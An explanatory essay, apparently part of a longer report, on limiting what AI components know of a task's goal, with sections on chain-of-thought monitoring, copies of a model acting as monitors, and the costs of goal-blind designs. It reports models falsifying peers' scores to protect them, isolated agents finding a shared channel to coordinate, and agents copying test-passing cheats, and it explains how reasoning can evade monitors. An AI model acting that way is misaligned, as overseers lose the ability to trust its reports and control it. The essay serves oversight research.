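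*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model's chain of thought can fail to show its reasoning. The model may encode the reasoning in the text, or it may not write it down at all. Paraphrasing helps with encoded reasoning but has no effect on reasoning the model doesn't write down.

A language model's structure limits how long it can reason without writing anything down. The model produces each token by passing text through a fixed stack of layers, each building on the one before. A model with 60 layers can therefore take at most about 60 steps in sequence before it has to produce a token. To reason for longer, it has to put an intermediate result into the text and read it back. As Roger and Greenblatt point out, a model that could encode its results would not need to make them readable. Over 1,000 tokens, its hidden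 reasoning could in principle run to 60 × 1,000 steps. A paraphraser removes most of that extra length, but the model can still take 60 steps inside the network.

Models are getting more done in those internal steps. OpenAI's November 2026 study of the model lifecycle estimated how hard a model is to monitor indirectly, by testing how well it solves problems without a chain of thought and how well it can shape the text of its chain of thought (controllability). Lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder based on these two measures, though it calls both imperfect.

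Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not encounter in training. If the model gives the *i*-th of *N* tokens a probability *pᵢ*, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were always guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers usually measure perplexity on the base model, before training it to follow instructions or reason at length.

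The link to unwritten reasoning matters because perplexity has started to improve quickly. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In that period, the models improved mainly through later stages of training and the move to written reasoning, which a monitor can read and a paraphraser can reword. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the post calls the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

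draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity can do more without writing. The post calls on all leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models, as OpenAI has done.

Changes in architecture can have the same effect. In November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released a small model that runs its middle layers three times for every token, so it can take more steps before writing anything. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes experiments on a research version with a variable number of passes. The length of task this version could handle without a chain of thought, measured in human working time, rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. With more passes, the model's written reasoning got shorter but remained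 legible, and the model did not become more prone to sabotage in tests.

Thirty-seven seconds is not long enough to value a company, so a model of this kind would still have to do most of that work in writing. But that may be long enough to notice that the chief executive wants the deal and to decide to favor it. The Concrete Roadmap accepts some unwritten reasoning for a similar reason. A safety argument requires only that a model can't do the dangerous part of a task silently. Developers may be able to show this for an attack that takes many steps, but it seems much harder to show for a slanted choice between two growth rates.

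Controllability matters more directly for paraphrasing, because a model that cannot control its wording will struggle to hide a message in it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had surprisingly little controllability. Larger models had somewhat more, but it declined quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. But the November finding was that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, so developers can't assume that more training will keep it low.

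A paraphraser is still useful between components that have separate contexts. A component can influence the next one only through the message it sends, however much it reasons without writing anything down, and the paraphraser controls the wording of that message. But a more capable recipient may need fewer clues to infer the goal. If the face can guess from the accounts and the form of the question that somebody wants to buy the pump maker, the mind's message does not have to convey this.

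## When a copy of the model checks the work

A weak model can reword a valuation well enough to serve as a paraphraser, but checking a valuation is harder. A weak monitor might not notice that the pump maker's growth estimate includes the same contract twice, so the company may want a monitor as capable as the model that did the work. Often the only model that capable is another copy of it.

Using a copy of a model to check its work is a form of untrusted monitoring. If the company can't rule out misbehavior by the model, it can't rule out misbehavior by the copy either, but it accepts the risk because a monitor it trusts may not understand the work. Developers already use closely related models to check each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an audit in which the earlier Mythos 5 questioned the new model and judged its behavior. *Construct validity of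 Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier assessment, warns that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions.

### Mistakes that the monitor shares

A copy can fail as a monitor without any intention to deceive, because it tends to make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this by having pairs of models judge the same claims. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

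*p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*)).

If the errors were independent, *ρ* would be 0, leaving only *p₁p₂*. Suppose the model that values the pump maker accepts 10% of false claims. The correlations below are averages that Gorbett and colleagues found, 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. The other inputs are made up for illustration.

| Monitor | False claims it accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept |
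|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| Weak model with independent errors | 50% | 0 | 5.0% |

In this example, a capable monitor from the same family works better than a weak one whose errors are independent, and a more accurate monitor helps more than one from another family. The measurements also suggest that switching families achieves little. Among 15 open models, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims on average, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a different method of reading the models' internal activations, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues caution that errors may overlap more when one model judges what another has written.

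Adding monitors helps less than one might expect because their errors tend to overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A group of *n* judges with average error correlation *ρ* provides about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges, so these ten were equivalent to about 3.5. The overlap also seems to grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

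These figures measure honest mistakes. A colluding monitor would approve whatever its partner needed it to, and its record on ordinary claims would not predict this.

### What collusion would require

A monitor can collude with the model it checks only if it recognizes that the work comes from an ally, shares a goal that a false approval would serve, and has some way to coordinate. Hiding information from the monitor can make each of these conditions harder to meet.

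Hiding who wrote the work makes it harder for a model to recognize its own text, but the evidence on how well models can do this at all is mixed. All three models in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) recognized their own text more often than chance, while *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that current models do not do so reliably and tend to attribute text to the GPT and Claude families. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which models that had to pick out their own answer picked the one they thought best. A monitor could also learn the author's identity from a file name or a line in its instructions, both of which a designer can easily remove.

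Hiding the purpose of the work can make it harder for copies of a model to act on an aim they share. If both copies want to please the executives, a monitor that hasn't been told about the purchase can't tell whether a high growth estimate would please them. Hiding the purpose doesn't help if the shared aim is to protect other models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models it tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes misbehaved to protect another model, although nobody had given them that goal. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a model that had to grade its peers sometimes falsified their scores when it thought no one was watching. The prompt did not mention protecting peers, and the model had learned of its relationship with them from documents in its environment, so a designer would also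 have to keep such documents from the monitor.

Copies of a model sometimes work against each other, even though they share the same weights. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents worked on mathematical conjectures. After one agent found a flaw in the proof checker, fake solutions spread to the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints without human prompting.

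Hiding the writer's reasoning from the checker makes coordination harder, since it removes text that could contain hidden signals or persuasive excuses. The work itself can still contain signals, and copies may not need any, because each could predict what the other would do by considering what it would do itself. A monitor might therefore allow a harmful action once it infers that a copy of itself took the action. Separation can also fail. Redwood Research's *Hugging Face incident* reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a shared channel and coordinated.

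### How lenient models are toward their own work

A model's favoritism toward its own work would have some of the same effects as collusion, and researchers can measure it directly. The 2024 study of self-recognition found that models rated their own texts above others that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognizing their own texts also favored them more, which suggested that hiding the author would reduce this favoritism.

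Most of a judge's apparent favoritism toward its own answers may come from its difficulty with the problem. A judge that can't solve a problem will often misjudge answers to it, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which a judge compared its own answer with a better one from another model. To separate favoritism from this kind of error, the researchers replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model and measured how much less the judge favored the replacement.

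On questions from the MMLU benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 35.5% of its vote, only 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4%, 23.3 points more than it gave other models'. Over 37,448 comparisons, with the vote for other models' wrong answers as the control, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and larger models generally showed more of it. Hiding who wrote an answer will not make a monitor stricter if it is lenient because it doesn't know the right answer.

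Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether disguising a model's answer makes that model less likely to favor it when judging. Five open models judged pairs of answers to questions about long texts, including some pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong. When another model replaced two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms, the judge recognized and chose that answer less often. The same change had much less effect when the judge was comparing two other models' answers, so a loss of quality is unlikely to explain the result.

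They then had each judge reword its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-preference rose, because a judge that could no longer go by style still favored the answer it agreed with. Paraphrasing what a monitor reads can therefore hide the author's style but not a belief that the author and monitor share. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same set of questions, two of the three models they tested showed no self-preference beyond what the control accounted for. The self-preference of the third, Llama 4 Scout, fell from 35.3 points to 6.5.

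The form of the conversation can affect a model's rating of work more than a statement of who wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of computer code and other actions. Each model rated the same work both in a fresh context, where it appeared in the user's message, and in a conversation where it appeared as something the model had just produced.

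In one test, when a model rated code patches in a fresh context, a random working patch had a 99% chance of scoring above a random failing one. That chance fell to 92% when the patch appeared as the model's own previous message, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In another test, a model was up to five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared as the model's own. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

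Simply stating who wrote the patch typically made a difference of less than half a point on a ten-point scale. A post on the same research, also called *Self-Attribution Bias*, adds that models showed little systematic leniency toward their own patches without these conversational cues. Anthropic has tested whether its models favor transcripts that carry Claude's name. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of that work, the bias was under 0.2 points out of ten for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but larger for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

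A company that uses a copy as its monitor should therefore start the copy in a fresh context, even though this costs more than continuing a conversation the model has already processed. Removing the author's name seems to help less, but it costs almost nothing. The company should also test the monitor on the model's own work. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias often disappeared when another model had written the code, so a test that uses other models' work could miss it. They think deliberate collusion is unlikely to explain their results. If so, a monitor can behave as if it were colluding without any plan to do so.

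### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in a team may also see one another's results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, committing to the design and predictions of each in advance. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test required a wrong answer. An agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer just for that test. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

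GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. When agents could read a shared record in which a teammate's cheat was marked "accepted", 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

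Rejecting the cheat only partly reduced copying. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, a second instance of GPT-5.6 Luna, effectively a copy of the agents whose submissions it reviewed, approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. The reviewer's strictness is encouraging, but the reviewer had no apparent reason to protect the cheaters, so the result doesn't show what a copy with such a reason would do.

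Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and nothing in the record marked its work as accepted. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. An agent cheated 44% of the time if at least one neighbor did, and 2% of the time otherwise. When the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

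The results support limiting what agents see of one another's work and starting new tasks in fresh contexts. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. But complete isolation would also block warnings. When honest agents in the networks warned their neighbors about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

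Another result is more relevant to what a designer should withhold. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases after being told that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Agents in teams with an empty record, who were not told this, cheated in 4 of 68. Telling agents how their work would be scored was enough to encourage cheating, even when they had no teammate to copy.

Imitation is different from collusion, which *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents, defines as coordination on a secondary objective that differs from the main one. Vaid's agents were still trying to get their code accepted, and the record contained a method and a sign that it would work. They did not need to recognize an ally or agree on anything. Most copied the cheat even when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84, compared with all 84 when it came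 from a teammate). The experiments are therefore a good reason to keep bad examples out of a component's context, but they are not direct evidence that isolation would stop a monitor from protecting a copy of itself.

### A monitor that doesn't know the purpose

Withholding information from a monitor can also stop it from recognizing harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a model's reasoning can reveal harmful intent before the model acts. A monitor that receives only the action misses this warning. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that bypassed safeguards by dividing a campaign among several agents. This is a single incident involving human attackers, so we can't infer from it how often a monitor that doesn't know the overall goal would miss harm.

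A monitor can miss a slanted valuation in the same way. If it checks ten estimates about the pump maker one at a time, it may find each one defensible. To notice that all ten favor the purchase, it has to know that somebody wants the purchase. But a copy that knows this may favor the purchase too, or make the same excuses for the estimates as the model that wrote them.

The company could divide the checking between two models. A capable copy, starting in a fresh context without the author's name or the purpose, could record its own estimates. The company could then tell a weaker model that it trusts about the purchase and have that model count how many of the original estimates favored the purchase more than the copy's did. Counting takes much less skill than valuing a firm, so the weaker model may be good enough for the part of the job that requires knowing the goal. The comparison would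 still miss any bias that the copy and the original author share, because both sets of estimates would be too high.

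## What a component loses when it does not know the goal

A monitor that doesn't know the purpose of a valuation can miss a slant in it, and the components that produce the valuation may also work worse without that knowledge. These problems come from not knowing the goal, so they apply whichever method the designer uses. Particular methods also have their own drawbacks: answering subquestions in separate contexts lowers accuracy, paraphrasing adds expense and delay, and MONA can miss good strategies that nobody foresaw.

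A component that knows only its subgoal can't tell when a different subgoal would do just as well. In an example from alignment researchers, a person who wants caffeine settles on coffee and starts a mental subprocess whose only aim is to get some. The coffee machine turns out to be broken. The parent process, whose goal is caffeine, would switch to tea, but the subprocess may keep trying to fix the machine or set off for a coffee shop. The example was originally about control, since a parent process has to be able to call off its subprocess.

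### Stepping back from a failing approach

Long tasks seem to require what some researchers call stepping back, which means abandoning an approach that no longer looks promising and returning to the larger goal to choose another. Suppose a task has ten stages with three options at each, giving 59,049 (3¹⁰) possible routes. If the first choice is wrong, a worker who tries every route that follows from it before reconsidering will fail 19,683 times. A worker who reconsiders after every move makes no progress either. Ideally, a worker steps back as soon as doing so would change what they do next. Judging when to do so requires some knowledge of the larger goal and the alternatives, which a goal-blind component lacks.

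People seem to be a counterexample, since they do useful research even though they can be slow to notice mistakes in their long-term plans. Someone who can't find a light switch in the dark quickly tries another way, but may spend years on a degree that doesn't serve their aims. The usual reply is that life plans rarely fail outright, whereas difficult research fails often and at every level. One proposal is to train AI systems to notice small, recent mistakes quickly, while accepting that they will be slow to notice mistakes in their high-level plans. A critic objected that this would limit the systems to moderately hard problems.

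The argument shows that the whole system has to be able to step back, but not that every component does. If the machine is broken, the coffee subprocess could stop after five minutes and report the problem. The time limit gives it a rough idea of how much effort coffee is worth without revealing that the aim is caffeine. A component that estimates the pump maker's growth could report that three years of sales records are missing instead of guessing. This works only if the component recognizes that it has failed and has a way to report it.

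Experiments partly support this account. *HIPIF* (2026) trained agents to divide long tasks into subgoals and review their progress on each. On simulated household tasks, an agent based on a 3-billion-parameter model scored 96.1% with both features, 87.8% without the review and 73.9% without the subgoals. Removing the review lowered the score less than removing the subgoals did, but it is also a milder change than hiding the goal.

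*SCOPE* (2025) comes closer to goal-blind work. One part of the system sets subgoals, and another, the "employee", pursues them without working from the final goal. Vague subgoals reduced performance only mildly, but performance collapsed when the researchers randomly swapped the names of items in the subgoals, so that the subgoals no longer served the final goal. An employee that knew the final goal might have noticed that it was collecting the wrong things.

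*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studied 250 attention heads, parts of a network that retrieve information from earlier text, in a 32-billion-parameter coding model. These heads repeatedly retrieved the current task from the prompt, and when the prompt did not specify the next operation, they retrieved the broader goal. A component that isn't given the goal can't retrieve it in this way, although the study didn't measure how much worse a model performs without it.

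How much a component loses by not knowing the goal probably depends on its level in the plan. *HaReCAP* (2026) handles a simulated agent's lowest-level actions locally to avoid repeated reasoning, but warns that doing the same with mid-level skills is riskier because they have to judge progress and decide when to stop. The system it builds on, *ReCAP* (2025), keeps all levels in one context and returns the remaining plan to the model after every subtask. This makes the plan easier to revise, but it also shows the model the goal again each time.

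### A million steps without a plan

Striking evidence that components can work with little context comes from the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had managed five or six disks, but their success rate collapsed with more.

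In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) made every move a separate task for GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the rules, a procedure, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned one move and the resulting position, and the next call received both.

To correct errors, the system asked for the same move several times, until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability *p*, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

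1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

Suppose a call makes a mistake once in 1,000 moves, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured for answers of normal length. The chance of completing the puzzle without an error then depends heavily on the required lead.

| Required lead (*k*) | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | Practically zero |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

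The system made every move correctly with a lead of three votes. It also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these tended to come from calls in which the reasoning had gone wrong. Most moves needed three votes, but one took 18 rounds. Three votes per move means more than 3 million calls, which is affordable only because each call is short and the model is cheap. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows slightly faster than the number of steps.

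Towers of Hanoi is unusually easy to split into separate calls. The procedure in the prompt has the model move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves that disk alone. The previous move and the current position therefore determine the next move. Each prompt also stated that the whole stack should end up on the third peg, so the calls were not goal-blind, but the model didn't need that information because the procedure had already turned the goal into exact rules.

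Meyerson and colleagues call this execution, as opposed to insight, and acknowledge that they tested only execution. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, agents also devised the splits themselves. With enough votes, they solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But there are well-known ways to split up multiplication, so this is only a small step toward insight.

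Voting on the pump maker's growth rate would be less reliable, because voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. Suppose each call has a 40% chance of giving the honest estimate and a 60% chance of giving the inflated one. A vote that requires a lead of three would then pick the honest estimate only 23% of the time. Hiding the chief executive's wish could help by removing a reason for the calls to err in the same direction. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that narrow assignments also make it harder for agents to collude, but the agents in their puzzle had no reason to collude.

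### Single agents and teams

Most work has no procedure that determines every step. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design. In independent teams, agents worked in isolation and a final step joined their results. In centralized teams, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. Decentralized teams debated, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with debate. The table gives average success rates, with the range across the four team designs.

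| Task | Single agent | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55–63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21–35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56–66% |
| Software engineering | 52% | 44–51% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17–35% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and finished. A centralized team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting needed one. The team then spent much of its limited budget on messages.

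Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Six benchmarks are too few to separate this effect from that of sequential steps, since single agents also did better on the planning task (57%) than on finance (35%). A low single-agent success rate does not guarantee a gain, since on command-line tasks single agents succeeded 34% of the time and centralized teams 28%.

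Teams also took more turns, averaging 27.7 for centralized teams and 44.3 for hybrid teams, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. For every 1,000 tokens, centralized teams had about a third as many successes as single agents, and hybrid teams a fifth.

Every design used the same task prompt, so these figures measure the loss from splitting a task, not from hiding its goal. A team that didn't know the goal would lose performance from splitting the task and might lose more from not knowing the goal. The independent design, which is closest to isolated components, succeeded 37% of the time across all the benchmarks, compared with 47% for single agents. But independent agents did much better than a single agent at financial analysis, so isolation need not be harmful when the parts really are separate.

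They also found that in centralized teams doing web research, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, in all three model families. This is encouraging for goal-blind designs, because a company could give the goal to a weaker model that it trusts and have stronger, goal-blind models do most of the work. However, centralized teams that mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams that used only the strong model.

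Later studies are less favorable to teams. *PACE* (2026) pooled 474 comparisons from eight studies in which the single agent could make several attempts or had the same computing budget as the team. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens for questions that require linking several facts. Single agents matched or beat all five team designs unless the researchers made them sufficiently worse at using their context. Some of the advantage that earlier studies attributed to teamwork probably came from extra computation.

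Teams of agents can still outperform a single agent when the task gives one agent too much to keep track of. In *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning*, replacing a hierarchy of planners with a single agent lowered the success rate from about 84% to 25%.

That paper (2026) attributes the difference partly to the shorter inputs each planner had to read. Teams can also be faster. In *RoboTeam* (2026), where agents controlled groups of robot arms, teams completed about as many tasks as a single agent but worked 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast. However, *SquidAgent* (2026) cites parallel systems that were slower than one agent.

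How an agent divides work among subagents can matter more than whether it uses them. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) measured the income agents' servers earned per hour of processor time from running a model. When the researchers required the agents to use subagents, the income of Claude Opus 5.5 rose from $7.31 to $10.32, while that of GPT-6.1 Sol fell from $9.70 to $2.09. GPT-6.1 Sol had assigned 18 subagents to individual settings and pieces of code, and they produced patches to the existing design instead of a new one. The subagents seem not to have questioned the design because none had a broad enough assignment to do so. But GPT-6.1 Sol also kept the graphics processors to itself, while Opus let its subagents test their work on them, so narrow assignments may not be the whole explanation.

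### Judgment about the purpose

People rarely put everything they want into their instructions. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, OpenAI asks models to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also calls for models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, and to use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend. Withholding the overall goal from a component removes some of that context.

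In the purchase example, suppose the pump maker's largest customer, which provides a quarter of the cash flow, can cancel its contract if the firm changes hands. A component that doesn't know about the purchase will probably treat the contract as secure. Assuming 2% growth, its answer would support a valuation of about $34 million, but the firm would be worth only about $26 million if the customer left after the sale. The goal is relevant evidence here, so a component without it may give the wrong answer even if its reasoning is unbiased.

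The designer could ask for a list of all clauses that would end a contract early, but only if they had anticipated the problem. A broader remedy is to tell the component that the firm may be sold and withhold only whether the chief executive wants the deal. Supporters and opponents of the purchase would both mention the possible sale, so mentioning it does not reveal which answer is preferred. The component can then judge what is relevant to the purchase with less pressure to reach a particular conclusion.

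A component can also know a purpose without pursuing it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. But the experiments with hints show that models often favor an answer when they know someone prefers it.

A component that doesn't know the purpose of its work can't refuse to serve a harmful one, so some part of the system that does know the purpose must be able to refuse.

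### Which tasks suit goal-blind work

Withholding the goal is most promising when the parts of a task need little information from one another, as in the financial analyses, and when someone can catch a bad result before it affects the rest. The work should also be predictable enough for the designer to write good assignments before it begins. The procedure for Towers of Hanoi made this possible.

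Splitting a task can make results worse even when the parts can be checked. *WybeCoder* (2026) had models write programs with proofs that a computer could verify. Splitting the work into subgoals helped Gemini 3 considerably, but Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better when one agent worked through the problem in sequence. A checker can reject a faulty proof but can't supply the context a worker needs to write a better one.

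The valuation of the pump maker contains work of very different kinds.

| Job | Separable? | Checkable? | Predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the cash flow from the accounts | Yes | Yes, against the accounts | Yes |
| Estimate long-run growth | Mostly | Only partly, until years later | Mostly, apart from surprises in the contracts |
| Choose what to investigate next | No | With difficulty | No |

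A goal-blind component can copy the cash flow with almost no loss. It can also estimate growth reasonably well if it is told that ownership may change and can report anything that doesn't fit its instructions. Choosing what to investigate next is much harder for it, because the choice depends on what the other components have found and what the company needs to decide. Miao and colleagues found that much of the slant in their AI analysts' work also entered through this kind of choice. If the designer gives the job to a component that is told which answer the chief executive wants, the system can change course when an approach fails, but it remains exposed to much of the bias that goal-blindness was meant to remove.
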